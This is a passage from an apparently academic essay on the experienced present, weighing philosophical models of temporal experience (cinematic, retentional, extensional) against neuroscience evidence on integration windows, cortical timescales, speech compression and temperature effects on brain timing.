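The best evidence for Pöppel comes from Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014), who looked for the window directly. In *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, they cut silent film clips into short pieces and shuffled them. If the brain combines everything within a window, it should cope with shuffling inside that window but not with shuffling over longer periods.

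People rated how hard the clips were to follow. In the first experiment, the shuffling covered periods of 0.8 to 12.8 seconds, and difficulty rose most sharply between 1.6 and 3.2 seconds. A second experiment with more closely spaced periods again found a sharp rise somewhere between 2 and about 3 seconds. White calls this the right kind of research but wants it repeated with other senses and other material. Playing the clips faster would also help, because the limit should stay at the same duration if it depends on time but shift if it depends on how much happens.

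Kent and Wittmann have replied briefly to White. They acknowledge that several independent mechanisms might underlie the different results, but say the results still point to a similar range of times. *Sub- and Supra-Second Timing in Auditory Perception* also continues to cite speech, tapping, reproduction and ambiguous figures as evidence for a mechanism that works over a few seconds.

"A similar range" is only loosely accurate. The two most consistent limits White found are about 1.5 seconds for the gap between grouped beats and about 5 seconds for the Necker cube. Montemayor and Wittmann's experienced moment can last from 0.3 to 3 seconds. So many brain processes take that long that some agreement is bound to occur by chance.

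Dainton's more basic objection is that none of Pöppel's evidence directly concerns the experience of change. To examine that experience, he uses a longer version of his clapping test. You clap three times, about a second apart, and ask yourself whether you are still directly aware of the first clap when you hear the third. Dainton expects you to say no, although the two claps are only about two seconds apart.

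Pöppel, who believes that the three-second windows follow one another like frames, could reply that the first and third claps might fall in different windows. If the claps start at a random point in a window, this should happen on two out of three attempts. But the first clap should still seem present on the remaining third, and people should notice that the result varies. The test is informal, and someone might mistake a vivid memory for direct awareness, but that mistake would make the present seem longer than it is, so a "no" is better evidence than a "yes".

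White points out other problems with separate three-second windows. Two words a few milliseconds apart would sometimes fall on different sides of a border, which would make speech harder to follow for no good reason. If the brain replaced the whole content of a window at each border, it would lose the start of any sentence longer than three seconds. The slow brain rhythm that Pöppel suggested as a possible basis for the windows occurs only in sleep or under anaesthesia.

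A few processes seem to have limits of two to three seconds, but there is little reason to think that they share a cause or that any of them determines how much people experience at once. There is therefore little support for Pöppel's view, which implies that the human present has a fairly stable length in clock time.

### Windows measured in content

White proposes instead that the amount of information a window holds determines its length in seconds. Different processes have different capacities. In speech, one process combines sounds into a syllable, another combines words into a sentence, and others work on paragraphs and whole stories. The brain then fits their results together into a single picture of what is going on, which White calls an envelope of integration. Its parts update at different times, and it has no overall length.

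His main evidence comes from Lerner and colleagues (2014), who played a recorded story at different speeds and found that windows shrank in proportion as the speech got faster, both for short sounds and for longer stretches of language. For example, if a sentence takes six seconds at normal speed and four seconds when the recording runs one and a half times as fast, a window that holds one sentence would shrink from six seconds to four. A window that always lasts three seconds would instead hold half the sentence at normal speed and three-quarters of it at the faster speed. In the experiment, the adjustment began to fail at double speed, and people also found the story harder to understand.

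If White is right, it makes no sense to look for the length of the present in seconds. Clock time could still matter, because the failure at double speed suggests that listeners can take in only so much speech per second. But as with the streams of lines, only the stimulus sped up, so the result doesn't show whether this limit would change in a faster brain.

White may also have generalised too far from speech. The readers in Roll's experiment marked phrases about every 2.7 seconds, however quickly the clauses arrived. In the experiments with streams of lines, the windows also depended on elapsed time. Some windows probably adjust to their content, while others last for a roughly fixed time.

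White's envelope is also not quite a rival account of the specious present. He deliberately leaves consciousness out of his review, and the envelope can include information from minutes ago if it helps make sense of a story, even though nobody still hears the story's opening by then. His criticisms count against a general window of three seconds, but they hardly affect Dainton's figure of half a second or Benussi's of 0.75 seconds, which concern how much change people can experience as a whole.

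White later proposed his own, much shorter present in *The perceived present*. He suggests that the brain labels new perceptual information as "present" and keeps it available to other processes for at most about 100 ms. Information about earlier events can be available at the same time, but with a different label. He thinks the holding time is a compromise, because information kept longer is more useful for further processing but also more out of date. On this account, 100 ms suits human perception, and the argument doesn't require every conscious being to have the same holding time.

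### A present with no length in seconds

Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, goes further and defines the width of the present without using time at all. He starts from the free energy principle, a theory on which living things keep themselves going by predicting what will happen to them and acting to stay in the states they prefer. To choose what to do, such a creature imagines the results of a possible plan and compares them with the results it wants. Bellingrath claims that the difference between the two simply *is* the width of the present:

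*T*(now) = *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*)

*Q* gives the probability of each outcome if the creature follows the plan, and *P* gives the probabilities it would prefer. The sum runs over all outcomes. *D*, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *Q* and *P* are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose a meditator wants a 90% chance of staying focused. One plan gives them an 80% chance and another gives them 50%. For the first plan, *D* is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. For the second it is about 0.51. The present should therefore be more than ten times as wide when they consider the second plan. Bellingrath describes this width as the length of the way to another version of yourself.

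He treats judgements of duration separately, proposing that the brain adds up the widths from all the plans it has considered and uses the total as evidence of how much time has passed. A period should seem long if the person considered many plans or if the plans were far from what they wanted, as is plausibly the case when someone is stuck in a queue.

Bellingrath tested the idea in a simulation of an agent that drifts between focus and distraction while watching for an unusual stimulus. When the agent finds a good enough plan, it stops considering others for a while, which leaves fewer widths to add up. Those widths are also small, so the agent underestimates the time that follows. This resembles a known effect in people, who perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is.

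The simulation reproduces the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the width of the present is the same thing as *D*. Bellingrath's main argument that they are the same is that people's sense of time and sense of self tend to change together, for example in boredom, meditation and some psychiatric conditions. But these senses could also change together because one influences the other, or because both depend on attention.

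The definition also implies that when someone listens contentedly to a song and expects exactly what they want, *D* is close to zero and their present has almost no width. Yet they still hear each note give way to the next. Bellingrath's quantity may be a better measure of how drawn out a moment feels than of how much change a person can perceive at once.

His model is still a clear example of a theory in which the width of the present doesn't depend on clock time, because *D* is a pure number calculated from probabilities. Two agents that considered the same plans with the same preferences would have presents of equal width, even if one spent a millisecond on each plan and the other spent a year. They would differ only in how much width they accumulated per second on an outside clock.

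## Must an experience last as long as what it presents?

Estimates of the experienced present, whether 100 ms or three seconds, describe how much time an experience covers, not how long the experience itself lasts. Suppose you hear three short notes, C, D and E, which start at 0, 0.5 and 1 second. The content of your experience is what it presents to you, in this case C, then D, then E, evenly spaced. The vehicle is the brain state or process that carries this content, and it has its own duration.

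The brain process underlying an experience needn't resemble what the experience presents in every way, since nothing in your brain turns green when you look at grass. But if experiencing a one-second melody requires a brain process that lasts one second, a brain that ran a hundred times faster than yours might be unable to have your experience.

### Three models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of how people experience change into three models. On the cinematic model, you have a series of momentary or very brief experiences, each containing only what you hear at the time, so no single experience contains the step from C to D. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind, and Philippe Chuard defends one now. Chuard accepts that people seem to hear one note give way to another but denies that they really do, so he has to explain why it seems that way. Tononi and Koch's account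 of experience as a succession of "snapshots" is in effect a cinematic model.

On the retentional model, each experience is brief but its content covers a stretch of time. If you hear the notes C, D and E in turn, then as E sounds you are in a single brief state that presents E as happening now, D as just past and C as slightly further past. The philosophers Edmund Husserl and C. D. Broad (in his later work) held versions of this model. Arstila points out that neither fully explained what it is for a note to sound "just past". Broad wrote of degrees of "presentedness" but never really defined the word. Husserl saw that sounding just past couldn't mean sounding faint, because people can hear a faint sound and a loud one as simultaneous.

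On the extensional model, the experience is itself spread out in time. It begins as you hear C and ends as you hear E, so it lasts about as long as the melody. Barry Dainton and Ian Phillips hold this view. (Dainton thinks a single experience covers half a second or less, so on his figures you would need several overlapping experiences to hear all three notes.)

The choice between the last two models depends largely on two principles that Izchak Miller stated in 1984. Retentionalists accept the first, that you can be aware of a succession only if you are aware of all of it at a single moment. Extensionalists accept the second, that an experience occupies the same interval as its content.

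Philosophers often support the first principle with James's remark that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, replies that the remark has two readings. It could mean that not every succession of feelings is a feeling of succession, which is certainly true, or that none is. The first principle needs the stronger claim, which doesn't follow from the weaker one.

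### The mirroring argument

Phillips defends what he calls the naïve view, that the temporal structure of an experience matches the apparent temporal structure of what it presents. The word "apparent" allows for illusions. On this view, if you mistakenly hear D before C, your experience of D comes before your experience of C.

He argues that time is special because it is the only thing that experiences obviously share with their objects. When a traffic light changes from amber to red, you can easily say which experience came first. When someone knocks twice, you can say whether your experience of one knock lasted longer than that of the other. But you would reject the question of which of your experiences of two coloured patches was itself redder, because experiences aren't red. People therefore seem to be aware of the timing of their own experiences, and it seems to match the timing of events.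 Anyone who denies the match has to say that experience misleads people about its own timing.

Daniel Dennett denies that an experience must last as long as what it presents. He distinguishes the time at which the brain represents an event as happening from the time at which it does the representing, and thinks the two can differ over short periods. In an experience of a flash followed by a bang, the part that represents the bang might occur first. He compares the brain to novels, letters and pictures, which can represent events in any order.

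Phillips objects that novels and pictures don't unfold in time as experience does. Films do, and within a scene the order of the pictures matches the order of the events they show. But speech unfolds in time too, and someone who says "the bang came after the flash" mentions the bang first. So neither comparison can help until we know whether experience is more like film or speech.

The best reply to Phillips is that experience is transparent. *Transparency, Time, and Perspective* (Hoerl, 2018) explains this as the idea that when we try to attend to our own perceptual experiences, we end up attending to the things we perceive. You may answer the question about the traffic light simply by recalling that amber came before red.

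Phillips accepts something close to this in his doctoral thesis, *Experience and time* (2009), where he claims that people always judge the timing of their experience by judging the apparent timing of events. But if he is right, people would give the same answers whichever model was true. Someone in a single brief state that presented amber as just past and red as present would also say that amber came first.

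Phillips can still ask why people accept questions about the timing of their experiences but reject questions about their colour. A retentionalist has a fairly good answer: experiences really do occur in time. If the amber light was on for three seconds, the experience of amber began well before the experience of red on all three models. The models disagree about periods of a second or so, within which a person might experience both lights together. Everyday judgements about which experience came first provide little evidence about periods that short. The mirroring argument therefore makes the extensional model seem natural without giving much evidence for it.

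### The trace-integration argument

In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), Geoffrey Lee argues against the idea that temporal experiences are extended processes whose structure mirrors the events they present. He thinks the strongest evidence comes from how the brain processes information about time, not from introspection.

His trace-integration argument starts with how a brain registers that note D followed note C. The signal from C may already have passed when D arrives, so the brain must have kept a trace of C. It combines this trace with the signal from D to form a state in which information about both notes is available at once. If your experience of the succession depends on that state, it needn't last as long as the succession did, or have an earlier part for C and a later part for D.

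In a model of motion detection that Hassenstein and Reichardt published in 1956, two neighboring light receptors, A and B, send signals to the same cell, but A's signal takes longer to arrive. Suppose it takes 50 ms longer. If a light moves from A to B in 50 ms, both signals arrive together and the cell responds strongly. If the light moves from B to A at the same speed, A's signal arrives 100 ms after B's and the cell hardly responds. The cell's activity indicates movement from A to B, but the activity needn't last 50 ms or move in any direction.

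This example concerns processing, so Lee also needs a link between processing and experience. He holds that an experience occupies exactly the same interval as the brain activity that realises it (its physical correlate). Nerve cells can't fire in an instant, so he takes a temporal experience to have a short duration. On his "atomist" view, though, it doesn't get its content from shorter experiences arranged in order. He describes his position in *Consciousness and the Passage of Time* as similar in some ways to Husserl's.

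An extensionalist can accept everything Lee says about traces and still deny that the combined state is the whole experience. Your brain might register the step from C to D shortly after 0.5 seconds and the step from D to E shortly after 1 second. Each of these events depends on a trace, but they occur about half a second apart, and the experience of the melody could be the whole process that includes both. Phillips notes that Dainton distinguishes processing from experience, so an extensionalist can adopt a retentionalist's account of the processing.

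Given this reply, trace integration doesn't refute the extensional model, but it does weaken the case for it. Once the brain has a state that carries information about both notes, it is less obvious why the experience of hearing them together should last longer than that state.

The answer might also vary between kinds of temporal experience. *The fragmentary model of temporal experience and the mirroring constraint* (Viera 2019) argues that temporal experience is not a unified thing, and so rejects both atomism and extensionalism as general theories. The brain could recode motion as Lee describes while preserving the timing of, say, slow changes in loudness.

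### Testing the models with integration windows

Some researchers identify the specious present with a "psychological moment", the longest integration window that a mental process uses. Arstila (2023), in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, asks whether the fact that two events fall within the same window would explain why people experience one as following the other.

Arstila compares two sounds played 50 ms apart from different places with a sound and a flash that are also 50 ms apart. People are likely to hear the two sounds as successive but report that the sound and the flash are simultaneous. Both pairs fit easily within any proposed specious present. Arstila concludes that fitting within it isn't enough for people to perceive succession, and that a separate perceptual process has to detect the succession.

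A defender of the specious present could say that the sound and the flash take different times to process, so the two pairs aren't equally spaced in experience. Arstila replies that a single specious present would still cover everything in both cases. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because two events can belong to the same specious present and still seem simultaneous.

He then argues that, if the detecting process takes the contents of the specious present as its input, people should hear both notes first and experience the succession slightly later. He estimates that the extra processing takes 50 ms or more for visual motion. People can detect differences of a few milliseconds between flashes, so he thinks they would notice such a lag, and they don't. But people who can separate two flashes may not be able to notice a delay between seeing the flashes and having an impression of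 succession, since they do much worse even when comparing the timing of a flash and a beep.

Arstila (2017), in *Temporal experiences without the specious present*, draws on a more direct test by Vincent Di Lollo. People saw twelve dots on a five-by-five grid for between 10 and 200 ms, then a blank screen for 10 ms, then dots in twelve of the remaining positions for 10 ms. They had to find the one position that stayed empty.

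People made almost no mistakes when the first display lasted 80 ms or less, but their performance fell quickly when it lasted longer. At 120 ms, almost 80% of the positions they wrongly chose as empty had held a dot in the first display.

Arstila takes this as evidence against any specious present. The gap between the displays was always 10 ms, so the first twelve dots should have remained in experience as just past, however long they had been on the screen. Instead, people seemed to lose the longer displays as soon as they ended. He concludes that experience contains only what is happening at a single moment.

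The conclusion goes too far, because the task required people to see all 24 dots as one pattern. On the retentional model, people would experience the first twelve dots as past when the second twelve appeared, and on the extensional model they would experience the first twelve before the second twelve. The dots would not form a single picture with one gap on either model. The results fit visible persistence, which is separate from the specious present.

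Arstila's theory, the dynamic snapshot view, allows momentary contents to include motion. After someone stares at a waterfall, a stationary object can seem to move without seeming to change position. People can also sense that something in a scene has changed without seeing what. These examples show that an impression of motion or change needn't include an object's earlier and later states.

The evidence for succession is weaker. Arstila suggests that listeners experience pure succession when they can tell that two sounds 2 ms apart aren't simultaneous but can't say which came first. But they might notice only that the pair sounds different from a single click, as Pockett's subjects did.

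As with the streams of lines, we could measure a window accurately and still not know how long the resulting experience lasts. There may also be no single window to identify with the specious present. Wilson (2022) argues in *Windows on Time* that the simplest version of the windows hypothesis can't explain how people combine information from different senses, and that the evidence suggests several overlapping windows with different functions.

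### Can an experience be instantaneous?

Retentionalists sometimes describe experiences as momentary, which could mean very short or having no duration at all. In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello consider the view that a person's most basic experiences, those not made up of simpler ones, all last at least some minimum time. They give three reasons for it. People seem to experience change directly, which might require an experience that lasts for some time. It is hard to imagine a pain that lasts for no time. And brain processes take time, so the experiences that depend on them plausibly do too.

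They nevertheless reject the minimum, because they think it makes consciousness depend on the future. In their example, you are staring at a red wall at noon while a perfect duplicate of you stares at an identical wall in another room. Just after noon, a bomb destroys the duplicate. The duplicate was surely conscious at noon too, because everything up to and including noon was the same in both rooms. Builes and Impagnatiello infer that, if you are conscious at a given time, you must be having some experience that doesn't extend beyond that time.

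Suppose every basic experience lasts at least 100 ms. If you are conscious at noon, some experience began at least 100 ms earlier and ended no later than noon. You were therefore conscious 100 ms before noon. By the same reasoning, you were also conscious 200 ms before noon, and so on without end. This implies that you have always been conscious, which is absurd.

The argument is valid, but defenders of a minimum can concede less than it suggests. Suppose the minimum is 100 ms. If you woke at 7:00 and have been conscious for an hour, an experience that started 100 ms ago can account for your being conscious now. Your being conscious depends on the future only during the first 100 ms after you wake, when no experience of the required length could have finished. Defenders would have to say that you are conscious 20 ms after waking only if the process continues for another 80 ms. Builes and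 Impagnatiello would object that a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding would then give you a 50% chance of being conscious already. This dependence on the future is odd, but much less absurd than having always been conscious.

Even if experiences have no minimum length, they might all take some time rather than being instantaneous. In the chain of reasoning about noon, each step back could then be half as long as the one before. Steps of 50 ms, 25 ms, 12.5 ms and so on never add up to more than 100 ms, so the chain needn't go back beyond the moment you woke. Builes and Impagnatiello doubt that anyone has a principled reason to hold this position, since most reasons for thinking that experience takes time also favour a minimum.

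The scope of the minimum matters more to the question of timescale than its length does. Builes and Impagnatiello define it only for the experiences a particular human being actually has, and they note that it implies nothing about other possible creatures. It therefore wouldn't rule out shorter experiences in a system with faster parts.

### What the models imply about clock time

On the retentional model, an experience that presents three seconds needn't last three seconds. Its vehicle might last 50 ms, and the model doesn't rule out a vehicle with the same content lasting 5 ms if the whole brain ran ten times faster.

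The extensional model looks more favourable to the absolute view. Phillips accepts that if you experience an event as lasting two seconds, your experience must itself last that long, but he doubts that experience ever presents an event as lasting two seconds, or any other number of clock seconds. The temporal properties he discusses are order, simultaneity and relative duration.

If everything in the three-note example ran ten times faster, including the listener's brain and the music, the notes would start at 0, 50 and 100 ms.

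| What the original experience presents about the gaps | What the extensional model requires | Can the faster listener's experience present the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Each lasts half a second | Two gaps of half a second in the experience | No |
| They are equally long | Two equal gaps, of any length | Yes |
| Each lasts as long as a certain amount of the listener's own mental activity | Two gaps that contain that much activity | Yes |

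An extensionalist defending the absolute view must show that people experience clock durations as such, not just ratios between durations or durations measured against their own mental processes, because only the first kind of content ties the experience to clock time. Accurate estimates of half a second wouldn't show that they do, since someone could learn what half a second feels like relative to the normal pace of their own thoughts.

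Extensionalists also have a reason not to say that experiences present clock durations. People in life-threatening accidents sometimes say that time slowed down. If someone really experiences a two-second accident as lasting six seconds in clock time, extensionalism requires the experience itself to last six seconds, which is hard to fit into a two-second accident. The problem is less severe if the experience presents only how long the accident lasts relative to the person's own mental activity, which may have sped up.

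Even if experience did present clock durations, the extensional model would support only the absolute claim about character. It would imply that the faster listener has a different experience, but not that she has less experience or none. The retentional model doesn't establish the relative view either. A retentionalist could hold that a brief state becomes conscious only if it lasts at least 50 ms by the clock, though the model gives no reason to think so.

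## What sets these durations, and do they stretch or shrink?

A listener's whole brain would run ten times faster only if every process in it sped up by that factor. No known brain does this. Different physical processes set different durations, and most things that speed up one process don't affect others or change them by a different amount.

### Where the milliseconds come from

Some of the delay arises in the sense organs. A light receptor has to run through a chain of chemical reactions before it signals, and according to Mogensen, human receptors need 30 to 60 ms just to begin signalling the brain. Assassin flies, which catch other insects in flight, take only 6 to 9 ms to process an image and prepare an action. In the ear, sound opens channels in the receptor cells mechanically, without such a chain of reactions, which is probably one reason people can tell two clicks apart at a much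 shorter gap than two flashes.

Further delays build up inside the brain. These are rounded textbook values for mammals:

| Source | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Nerve impulse | about 1 ms |
| Fast excitatory current at a synapse (a junction between nerve cells) | 2–5 ms |
| Slow excitatory current at a synapse | 50–150 ms |
| Membrane time constant of a cell in the cortex | 10–30 ms |
| Travel time across the human brain | about 2 ms in the thickest fibres, 30 ms or more in thin ones |
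| Temporary change in a synapse's strength after use | hundreds of ms |

The membrane time constant, *τ*, describes how quickly a cell loses the effect of an input. The input changes the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the change then leaks away:

*V*(*t*) = *V*(0) × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

With a *τ* of 20 ms, 78% of the change is left after 5 ms and only 5% after 60 ms. A cell that needs two inputs to fire may therefore fire when they arrive 5 ms apart but not when they arrive 60 ms apart. This gives the cell an integration window of a few tens of milliseconds, without sharp edges because the effect of the older input fades gradually.

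Most of these values are far too short to explain a window of 450 ms, let alone one of several seconds. Feedback can make up the difference. Suppose cells in a group excite one another, so that each unit of activity produces *w* units of new activity, where *w* is less than 1. The feedback partly replaces what leaks away, and the activity of the group fades with a time constant of

*τ*(group) = *τ* / (1 − *w*)

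If *τ* is 20 ms, a *w* of 0.5 gives 40 ms, 0.9 gives 200 ms and 0.95 gives 400 ms. Activity in a loop can thus last many times longer than it would in any of the loop's parts alone, and a small increase in connection strength can double its duration.

In larval zebrafish, the cells of a circuit that holds the eyes still keep firing after a burst of input. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* cites decay times for this firing from 0.5 to 50 seconds among the cells of a single larva. Simple feedback with a 20 ms time constant would need a *w* of 0.9996 to reach 50 seconds. It is hard to see how a living circuit could keep its connections that exact, so slower processes inside the cells or synapses probably help.

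The formula also implies that if every membrane time constant were halved in a faster brain and *w*, which has no units, stayed the same, the loop's duration would halve too.

Temporary changes in synapses offer another way to keep track of time. In *Time and the Brain*, Eagleman, Tse and colleagues describe a theory in which a network needs no separate clock. Each input changes the network's synapses slightly for a few hundred milliseconds, so the state a second input meets depends on how long ago the first one came. In a test of the theory, people judged the length of short intervals after hearing or seeing a distracting stimulus. Their thresholds for 100 ms intervals were twice as high when the distractor came at an unpredictable time as when it came at a fixed time. One-second intervals showed no such difference. The theory predicts this result if the distractor leaves the network in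 an unpredictable state that fades by the end of a one-second interval. The result also suggests that the brain times a tenth of a second and a whole second in different ways.

### Slow areas and fast areas

Neural activity persists for different lengths of time in different parts of the cortex. To measure this, researchers record a cell while an animal waits for a task to begin and count the cell's impulses in successive periods of, for example, 50 ms. If the cell fires more than usual in one period, it tends to fire more in the next few as well. The correlation between counts fades as the periods get further apart, and the time constant of that fading is the area's intrinsic timescale.

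Recordings from 26 macaques gave timescales of 64 to 77 ms for a visual area that processes motion, 91 to 138 ms for a parietal area further along the visual pathway, and 127 to 195 ms for the side of the prefrontal cortex. The anterior cingulate cortex, deep in the frontal lobe, had the longest, at 257 to 340 ms. After 100 ms, the fading part of the correlation drops to 27% of its starting value if the timescale is 77 ms, but only to 73% if it is 313 ms.

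The same pattern appears in touch, where the primary area had a timescale of 65 ms and the secondary area 149 ms. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* (2025) studies the pattern in marmosets and cites evidence for it in mice, macaques and humans. Connections within and between brain areas can explain much of it. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* describes a model of the monkey cortex, built from anatomical data on these connections, that reproduced the fast sensory areas and slow frontal ones.

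If feedback sets these timescales, they should be adjustable, and they are. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* (2023) reports that timescales in visual cortex change when an animal attends to something. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* (2026) finds that one cortical area can control the timescales of another. *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* (2026) finds that timescales also change through childhood and adolescence, then stabilise in adulthood.

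These figures measure how quickly spontaneous activity fades in a waiting monkey, not how long an experience lasts. An area with a timescale of 300 ms can hold information for much longer than that, and in three of the areas, traces of earlier rewards lasted roughly ten times as long as the intrinsic timescale. But the hierarchy makes a single "speed of the brain" seem unlikely, since neighbouring stages of one pathway differ in timescale by a factor of two.

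### Speeding up the input

White's case for windows measured in content rests mainly on an experiment with speech. Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech*, scanned the brains of people listening to a seven-minute story. Different versions lasted 50%, 75%, 150% or 200% of the original time, all at the original pitch.

The group already knew roughly how much of the story affected each brain area's response, from an earlier study in which they played the same story with its words, sentences or paragraphs scrambled. Early auditory areas responded in much the same way whatever the order. An area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded consistently only when whole paragraphs, averaging about 38 seconds, stayed intact.

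In the new study, Lerner and colleagues stretched or squeezed each recorded response to the length of the original story and checked whether it matched the response to the original. The responses matched in both kinds of area, though the match began to break down when the story was played at double speed.

This doesn't show that the windows themselves shrank. A response can follow the pace of its input while the window stays the same, as Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*. A gauge that always shows the average rainfall over the past minute behaves similarly. If a storm passes in half the usual time, the reading rises and falls about twice as fast, but the gauge still averages over a minute.

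They therefore measured the windows more directly, with electrodes in the brains of people being treated for epilepsy or other conditions. They played short segments of speech, each in two different contexts. If the window is shorter than the segment, at some moment it will contain only that segment, and the response at that moment will be the same in both contexts. If the window is longer, some of the surrounding speech will always affect the response. The shortest segment that produces matching responses therefore gives the length of the window.

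The speech was either compressed or stretched by a factor of about 1.7, so each syllable and word lasted about three times as long in the slow version as in the fast one. A window that held a fixed number of syllables should have tripled in length. The measured windows lengthened by only about 5% of that change on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a 200 ms window for fast speech would become about 211 ms for slow speech, whereas White's idea predicts 600 ms.

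Their method can detect windows that follow content, as a test on an artificial neural network that converts speech to text showed. After training on ordinary speech, the network's later layers had windows that stretched with the words. An untrained copy showed no such change. So a system can learn such windows from speech, but the human auditory cortex apparently relies on them very little.

*Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about individual cells in ferrets. Their windows lasted roughly 15 to 150 ms and did not stretch or shrink to match sounds played at half or twice the normal speed. In Columbia University's announcement of the human study, Nima Mesgarani, one of its senior researchers, described auditory cortex as supplying a consistently timed stream that other areas must turn into language.

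These results remove much of White's support for windows under a second. They don't settle the question for longer windows, because Norman-Haignere and colleagues had too few long segments to measure windows of several seconds outside auditory cortex. Someone following a story must combine each sentence with the one before it however slowly the speaker talks, so at some stage integration surely does depend on content rather than a fixed duration. The human brain seems to use fixed durations at early stages of processing and more flexible ones later.

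A fixed window of 200 ms doesn't support the absolute view, because this experiment, like the one with the streams of lines, changed the speed of the stimulus and not the speed of the brain. A window that depends on membrane time constants and feedback would stay at 200 ms in this experiment but would still shrink in a faster brain.

### Why very fast speech stops making sense

According to *A Temporal Bottleneck in the Language Comprehension Network*, people can still follow speech at about 400 words a minute, compared with about 150 in normal speech. In its experiment, sentences remained intelligible when compressed to 60% of their natural duration, were difficult to understand at 40%, and were unintelligible at 20%. Activity in the sensory areas varied in proportion to the duration of the stimulus.

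Fast speech becomes easier to follow when experimenters insert short silences into it. Each sound is as compressed as before, but fewer syllables arrive per second. *Phase Alignment of Low-Frequency Neural Activity to the Amplitude Envelope of Speech* puts the limit for comprehension at about eight syllables a second. Many researchers think comprehension fails above this rate because a slow brain rhythm can no longer synchronize with the speech. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that cells which respond to sudden rises in loudness need a short time to recover between responses.

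Either way, the speed of the listeners' brains sets the limit, so a brain with faster rhythms or quicker recovery could have a higher limit.

Gütig and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Time-Warp–Invariant Neuronal Processing*, proposed a way for single cells to adapt to the rate of speech. A cell's time constant depends on how easily charge leaks out through its membrane:

*τ* = *C* / (*g*(leak) + *g*(synapses))

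*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the two *g* terms measure how easily current flows through channels that are always open and through synaptic channels, which open in response to input. Faster speech opens more synaptic channels per second, so charge leaks away sooner and the time constant falls. If synaptic channels carried nearly all the current, doubling the speed of speech would roughly halve the time constant. The mechanism is physically plausible, but Norman-Haignere and colleagues measured only a small change, which suggests that it has little effect on the integration windows of auditory cortex.

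### Speeding up the task

Animals can also change the pace of their brain activity when a task requires it. In a study that Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Keeps Time* covered in 2017, Jing Wang, Mehrdad Jazayeri and colleagues trained monkeys to produce time intervals of different lengths and recorded cells in the medial frontal cortex, near the middle of the front of the brain. Individual cells fired in complicated patterns that stretched or shrank to fit the interval. A cell whose firing peaked halfway through a short interval tended to peak about halfway through a long one.

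Cells in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that sends signals to this area, didn't show the same scaling, so the team concluded that the scaling arises within the cortex. They also trained artificial networks on the task and found that the strength of a steady input determined how fast a network's activity moved through the same pattern.

This comes closer to rescaling than the speech experiments do, because a process inside the brain changes speed. But only that process changes, while the monkey's membrane time constants and nerve fibres stay the same. In the long interval, each cell therefore takes more of its time constants to do the same thing. This changes the ratios between durations, which uniform rescaling would preserve.

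### Warming and cooling

Temperature affects nearly every process in a cell, which makes it the most natural way to try to slow or speed up a brain. Biologists describe the effect with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when its temperature rises by 10 °C. For a change of Δ*T* degrees, the speed changes by a factor of

Q10^(Δ*T*/10)

The opening and closing of channels in a cell's membrane typically has a Q10 of 3. A fever of 39 °C is 2 °C above normal, so it would speed up such a process by a factor of 3^0.2, or about 1.25, and shorten a duration of 100 ms to about 80 ms. The flow of charged particles through an open channel has a much lower Q10, around 1.3, and would hardly change.

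| Q10 | Duration at 37 °C | At 39 °C | At 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 100 ms | 95 ms | 130 ms |
| 2 | 100 ms | 87 ms | 200 ms |
| 3 | 100 ms | 80 ms | 300 ms |

Cooling a brain evenly therefore slows some processes more than others. If two processes took equally long at 37 °C, one with a Q10 of 3 would take more than twice as long at 27 °C as one with a Q10 of 1.3.

Cooling can change what a circuit does as well as how long it takes, because it can slow some parts more than others. In Hassenstein and Reichardt's motion detector, one of the two signals is delayed by 50 ms. Suppose the cell responds if the signals arrive within 20 ms of each other. If the delay has a Q10 of 3 and the cell's tolerance has a Q10 of 1.3, cooling by 10 °C lengthens the delay to 150 ms and the tolerance to 26 ms. The detector then responds to movement at a third of the original speed, as it would if everything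 had slowed threefold, but it also responds to a much narrower range of speeds. A change in experience after cooling might come from a change like this rather than from the slowing itself.

Michael Long and Michale Fee reported in 2008 that when they cooled HVC, a nucleus (a cluster of nerve cells) in the songbird brain, the birds sang more slowly. The short elements of the song stretched along with its overall length, and the sounds themselves changed very little. Cooling RA, a nucleus that receives HVC's signals and passes them on towards the muscles, had no noticeable effect on the timing. Long and Fee concluded that HVC helps to set the tempo, perhaps because its cells fire one after another, so that slowing each step slows the whole song.

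The song slowed, but the bird's muscles and vocal organ stayed warm, so they produced much the same pitch. For example, a note at 600 cycles a second would contain 72 cycles of sound instead of 60 if it stretched from 100 ms to 120 ms. The bird also heard its slower song with a hearing system at normal temperature. The experiment is good evidence about where the song's timing comes from, but not about how the song seemed to the bird.

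Work on temperature and time in humans goes back to the 1930s, when the American physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his feverish wife to count seconds and found that she counted too fast. John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak reviewed the later research in 1995. In most of the studies, raising people's body temperature made them judge time as if an internal clock had sped up. A smaller number of studies provided some evidence that cooling had the opposite effect.

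The direction of the effect is what one would expect if the clock depends on chemical reactions. If its rate doubles with every 10 °C (a Q10 of 2), a fever of 39 °C should speed it up by about 15%, and someone asked to count out a minute would finish in about 52 seconds. But heat also causes discomfort and makes people more alert, and either change could affect their estimates.

We can't tell from these results whether warmer people feel more time go by, because the results are judgements of duration. People presumably make these judgements by comparing the current pace of their internal clock with what they learned about seconds at normal temperature. Someone whose entire brain had sped up by 15% would also finish the minute early, whether or not their experience felt any different.

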